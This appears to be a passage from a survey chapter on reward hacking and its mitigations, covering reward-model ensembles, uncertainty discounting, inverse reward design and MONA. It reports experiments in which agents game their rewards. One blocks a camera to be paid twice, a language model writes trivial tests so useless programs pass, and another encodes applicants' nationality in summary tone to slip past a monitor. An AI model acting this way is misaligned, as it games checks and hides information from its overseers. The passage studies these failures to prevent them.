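Suppose five models score a good response at 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0, and a nonsense response at 1.5, 1.4, 1.6, 1.5 and 6.0. The nonsense response has the higher mean, 2.4 to 2.0, because of one faulty model. The good response has the higher minimum, 1.9 to 1.4. It also has the higher penalised mean, 2.0 to 0.8, when the penalty is λ times the variance and λ is 0.5.

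Their experiment followed the design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters in place of a human labeller. Because human labellers often disagree, they also ran a version in which 25% of the labels were wrong. Each ensemble had five models that differed only in their random seeds. The main results come from reward models with 44 million parameters and best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt. With clean labels, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over a single model, and with noisy labels by about 75%. The gold score did not decline when the ensemble's scores were combined by taking the lowest score or a penalised mean, but it did with a plain mean when the labels were noisy.

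Ensembles were less effective under reinforcement learning. They reduced overoptimisation but did not stop it until Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably. So the two techniques work well together, and the smaller penalty needed with an ensemble lets the policy move further from its starting point.

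These results may overstate how much ensembles help, because random mislabelling produces errors that differ from one model to the next. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human comparisons. They pretrained five language models from scratch and turned each into five reward models, using different random seeds at both stages. For summaries of online posts, the 25 smallest reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, averaging 65.8% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time.

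Reward models from the same pretraining run agreed with each other more, including about responses that models from other runs rated poorly. An ensemble of models from five different pretraining runs therefore worked better than five models fine-tuned from a single run with different seeds. Coste and colleagues had used the second kind, which takes less compute. Both ensembles worked better than a single model.

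Combining scores takes some care because training on comparisons leaves an arbitrary constant in each reward model's scores, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. If one model scores every response to a prompt three points lower than the others do, that model's score is always the lowest, and taking the lowest score gives the rest of the ensemble no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero. Even so, taking the lowest score did worse in their tests than the alternatives.

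No way of combining scores helped with mistakes that every model made. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants trained to be helpful overused formulaic answers. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the ensemble's average differs systematically from the true reward, adding models makes the policy converge on the one that is best for the biased average. For example, if each model has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 and all share a bias of 1 towards long answers, averaging 25 models cuts the independent error to 0.2 but leaves the bias at 1.

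### Discounting what looks uncertain

An agent can apply the same distrust to its own value estimates. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, combines two signs of trouble, disagreement within an ensemble of value functions (σ_m) and disagreement among the people who rate the agent's steps (σ_h). The agent picks the action with the highest

J(s, a) = μ(s, a) / ( 1 + λ [ α σ_m(s, a) + β σ_h(s, a) ] )

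where μ is the ensemble's average value. In the experiments λ was 2 and both α and β were 0.5, so the denominator was simply 1 + σ_m + σ_h. An action worth 6 with disagreements of 0.5 and 1 then scores 2.4, and loses to an action worth 5 with disagreements of 0.1 and 0.1, which scores 4.2.

The method assumes that a reward is likely to be wrong where the estimates disagree. Singha tested it on a 10 × 10 grid with a goal that gave a reward of 10 and three traps that each gave a reward of 4 but were bad for the true objective. In the last 100 episodes, an ordinary deep Q-network visited the traps about 4,290 times and the new method 274 times, a reduction of 93.6%. Conservative Q-learning did no better than the ordinary network, presumably because it lowers only the values of rare actions and the traps were common in the data.

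The test was nearly circular, however. The three human raters were simulated, and one had noise with a standard deviation of 1.0 at the traps and 0.2 everywhere else, so the raters' disagreement marked the traps by design. Even without the raters, the ensemble's disagreement reduced trap visits from 16.2 to 4 on a 6 × 6 grid. Adding the raters reduced them to about zero.

On the smaller grid, the agent avoided the traps but didn't complete the task. Its final true return was −4.0, which is what an agent gets when it uses all 40 steps allowed in an episode, at a penalty of 0.1 each, without reaching the goal.

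Another weakness of the formula is that it favors uncertainty when values are negative, because dividing by a larger number then raises the score. For example, a −4 whose disagreements add up to 3 scores −1, which beats a −2 with no disagreement. A designer would have to shift the rewards so that all values are positive, or subtract the uncertainty instead of dividing by it, as Coste and colleagues do. Training with the ensemble also takes two to three times as much compute.

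### Learning how much to trust a bonus

If there is a true reward, even one that arrives only at the end of a long task, the system can use it to check the proxy. PIES does this by fading the advice out on a fixed schedule. Gupta and colleagues instead learn how much weight the designer's bonus deserves, and the weight can differ from state to state:

r_φ(s, a) = φ₁(s, a) + φ₂(s) · true reward + φ₃(s) · bonus

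Training runs on two levels. On the inner level, an ordinary algorithm trains a policy on the blended reward r_φ until the policy stops changing. On the outer level, the system adjusts φ so that this final policy earns more of the true reward alone. It chooses the adjustment by calculating how a slight change in φ would change the final policy, which assumes that the inner training does reach one.

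Many blends may produce equally good policies, including one that ignores the bonus. The system therefore also learns the discount factor used in the inner training, with a small penalty for high values. This favours blends that even a short-sighted agent could learn from, so a helpful bonus keeps its influence.

In the corridor, the bonus of 0.5 for each step right traps the agent, but any bonus below about 0.27 is harmless. If an outer level lowered φ₃ from 1 to 0.5, the bonus would fall to 0.25, and the true return from cell 1 would rise from 0 to 0.81.

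Gupta and colleagues tested the method with good and bad bonuses. In a pole-balancing task with a maximum score of 500, one bonus rewarded the actions of a good policy and the other rewarded those of a very poor policy. In the second task, where a car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, the bonus for high speed was only partly helpful.

| Reward in training | Pole, good bonus | Pole, bad bonus | Car, bonus for speed |
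|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus simply added | 498.9 | 9.0 | 0.63 |
| Bonus used as a potential | 9.0 | 500 | 0.00 |
| Learned blend | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.90 |

The learned blend was never far from the best result. The strange results for potentials don't contradict the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell, because the potential here depended on the action and Gupta and colleagues left out the correction that such potentials need. Without it, repeating an approved action brings a negative bonus, so both the good and the bad advice discouraged the actions they recommended.

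In a grid with a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and 50 for entering the central cell, agents trained on the sum of the two rewards learned to circle around the centre. Learning weights for the two rewards turned the bonus at the centre into a penalty. The method also scaled to a simulated running robot with continuous movements. When the researchers quadrupled a penalty for effort, agents trained on the simple sum stopped learning, while those trained on the learned blend still made progress.

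All this depends on the agent being able to reach the true reward. If no policy from the inner level reaches the goal, every setting of φ earns the same true return, and the outer level has no basis for improving φ. Reward-free learning has no outer level.

### Reading the written reward as evidence

Designers usually write a reward with particular situations in mind, and an agent can take that into account. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence about the true one instead of as its definition. In its example, a robot moves over grass and dirt towards a target, and its designer has given sensible rewards for all three. The robot later comes across lava, which the designer never thought of. The written reward doesn't cover lava, so a robot that follows it literally may drive straight through.

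The method rests on one assumption, that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. In symbols:

P( w̃ | w*, M̃ ) ∝ exp( β · E[ w*ᵀ φ(ξ) ] )

Here w̃ is the written reward, w* is the true one, and M̃ is the environment for which the designer wrote w̃. The path the robot would take in M̃ if it followed w̃ is ξ, and φ(ξ) counts the features of that path, such as the number of grass cells. The bracketed expression is therefore the true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces. The constant β sets how skilled the designer is. When β is zero, every written reward is equally likely, and when β is high, the designer nearly always writes one that works.

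Bayes' rule then turns this around and gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the written one:

P( w* | w̃, M̃ ) ∝ exp( β · w*ᵀ φ̃ ) · P(w*) / Z(w*)

where φ̃ is the average feature count, P(w*) is the probability before the robot has seen w̃, and Z(w*) adds up the first term over all the rewards that the designer could have written. If M̃ contains no lava, φ̃ contains none either, and a true reward that gives lava −10 is exactly as likely as one that gives it +10.

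Uncertainty about the reward doesn't by itself make a robot cautious if it maximises the expected reward. Suppose a short path crosses one lava cell and is worth 5 apart from the lava, while a detour is worth 4. If lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10, the short path is worth 5 on average, so the robot takes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot maximise the worst case over a sample of likely reward functions. The short path is then worth −5, so the robot takes the detour.

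The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The robot avoided the lava reliably when it had a separate indicator for each type of terrain. It still mostly avoided lava in a harder version, where it saw only 50 numbers per cell and the designer fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target. When the designer first trained a classifier on the three known types, both the new method and the robot that took the reward literally did much worse, because the classifier sometimes labelled a lava cell as the target.

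The same inference helps with a simple kind of reward hacking. Suppose two sensors always agree in training and the designer's reward uses only the first. A reward based on the second would have produced the same behaviour, so the robot treats both rewards as possible. In a new environment where the sensors disagree, it heads for a target that both detect.

A robot that assumes the worst about everything new also avoids new things that would be good, such as a pot of gold. The method can work only if the candidate rewards include one close to the true reward, and these experiments used only rewards that are weighted sums of features. The method also has to solve a planning problem for each candidate, which was feasible on small grids.

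*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) uses the same formula to make the designer's job easier. The designer writes a separate reward for each training environment, without worrying whether it suits the others, and the robot combines the rewards by multiplying their likelihoods. This assumes the designer's errors are independent, which is false if the designer forgets about lava in every environment. The robot can also learn about lava only from environments where it would have mattered.

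### Leaving the planning to an overseer

A robot that drives into lava has made a single bad move. Some reward hacks take several moves that each look harmless, and an overseer who checks the steps one at a time may not notice them. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove the agent's incentive to find such plans. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The agent chooses each action to maximise

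r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

and nothing that comes later. The first term is the immediate reward. The second is an overseer's approval, an estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. TAMER treats a trainer's praise in the same way, but Knox and Stone chose that arrangement because it made learning work, while Farquhar and colleagues chose it for safety.

Their simplest environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box go in. Each box in the hole earns a reward of 1, and each step subtracts 0.01. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can collect the reward for a box twice. Suppose the intended route takes 10 steps and the route that blocks the camera takes 20. The intended route earns 0.9 and the blocking route earns 1.8, so an agent that plans ahead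 blocks the camera. Under MONA, the later rewards don't count towards the decision to block, and the overseer sees no use in that step. In tests with a neural network, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera in 91.5% of episodes. The MONA agent never blocked it and did the intended task in 99.9% of episodes.

In one of two further experiments with a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, the model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program, which earned reward for passing those tests. A judge checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct tests that all had the same answer, so a useless program could easily pass them. With MONA, the reward for passing could not influence how the model wrote the tests. Across ten runs of each method, the model trained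 with MONA earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

In the other experiment, the model summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. In the data the researchers built, nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality, although a monitor that penalised any mention of it found almost nothing. The model had learned to describe the same finances favourably for some nationalities and doubtfully for others. The MONA model's decisions didn't change when the researchers changed the nationality. The monitor seems to have mattered little, since the results were much the same in a run where the researchers accidentally reversed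 the sign of its penalty.

Both methods received the same rewards in these experiments, so the difference came from the shorter planning horizon alone. Farquhar and colleagues also proved that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the current approval, for example by making an action sound better than it is.

The approval must not depend on what happens next. In another version of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model finished the task from each summary, and the resulting reward served as the approval. The agent soon learned to hide the nationality in the summary's tone, where the frozen copy could detect it. The requirement also rules out the automatic step labels used in mathematics, because they depend on the outcome of the solution.

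MONA prevents an agent from discovering good plans that its overseer wouldn't recognise. When DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol at Go, its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An agent that needs approval for each move would probably not have learned it. In Camera Dropbox, a fully short-sighted agent also became less reliable as the researchers added noise to the approval. Letting it plan a few steps ahead restored its performance, but when it planned further than that, it went back to blocking the camera. Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and intended it for agents whose plans people can no longer check.

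It also does nothing about hacks that take a single step, such as a program that looks up the expected answer for each test case or a chatbot reply that flatters the user.

The hardest part in practice may be obtaining the approval, which in the original Camera Dropbox experiment came from the exact value function of an honest policy. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) instead trained one model to predict the probability that a step belonged to intended behaviour and another to predict the probability that it belonged to a hack, and used the difference as approval. The best agent never blocked the camera but did the intended task in only 11.9% of episodes. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it had learned little about either the task or the hack. The result therefore doesn't show whether learned approval would still prevent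 hacking in an agent trained long enough to be useful.

### Asking the expert again

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to be the real solution to a flawed reward, since a robot that can detect its own uncertainty about lava could ask. Two later methods build on their formula. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the designer selects a reward from a set of options, and each choice is evidence about the true reward. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), the system proposes new environments and asks the designer for a reward in each, choosing those where the answer should most reduce the return lost once the robot is deployed.

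The choice of question matters because many answers are uninformative. Suppose the robot thinks lava is equally likely to be harmless or deadly. On a map without lava, the designer would write the same reward in both cases, so the robot would learn nothing about lava. On a map full of lava, the designer might penalize it with probability 0.9 if it is deadly and 0.2 if it is harmless. A penalty would then raise the robot's probability that lava is deadly from 0.5 to 0.82, and a second penalty on another such map would raise it to 0.95 if the designer's mistakes are independent.

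Choosing which situations the expert labels can save many labels when the dangerous situation is rare. In the corridor with a closet, one in 1,000 of the expert's actions was a step through the door. Collecting ten labels there would take about 10,000 labels chosen at random, but only ten if the system requests labels at the door. If a trained agent goes through the door in every episode, the system doesn't even need to choose, because any ten of the agent's episodes would contain the mistake. It therefore helps to collect labels repeatedly on the agent's current behavior.

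The number of rounds this takes is best documented for language models. Wolf and colleagues' experiments and Gao, Schulman and Hilton's formula both suggest that each further round helps less, but both results come from gold models, which answer every question instantly, rather than from people. With human feedback, ICoPro needed fewer than 500 labels for each simple game or driving task, and PVP's supervisors drove for over a third of the training steps.

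Asking the expert for more feedback fails when nobody thinks to ask, or when the expert can't tell that anything is wrong. An ensemble of learned proxies can flag cases to ask about, namely those on which its members disagree. It won't flag long-winded summaries that all its members score highly, and an expert who also prefers long summaries would approve them anyway.

### Matching the technique to the problem

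The previous section traced the gap between a proxy and the true objective to missing coverage, expert error, misread feedback and pressure from optimisation. Most of these techniques deal with one or two of the four:

| Technique | Divergence it addresses | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on new visits | Pressure from optimisation | An acceptable base policy |
| Ensembles and discounting | Random expert error; missing coverage, where estimates disagree | Models that make different mistakes |
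| Two-level optimisation | Expert error and misread feedback in a bonus | A true reward, however sparse |
| Inverse reward design | Missing coverage; a written reward read too literally | Candidate rewards that include the true one |
| MONA | Pressure from optimisation over several steps | An overseer who can judge steps in advance |
| Asking again | Missing coverage | An expert who recognises the new problem |

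If all the experts make the same mistake, every technique in the table can fail to detect it except two-level optimisation, which checks the proxy against a true reward.
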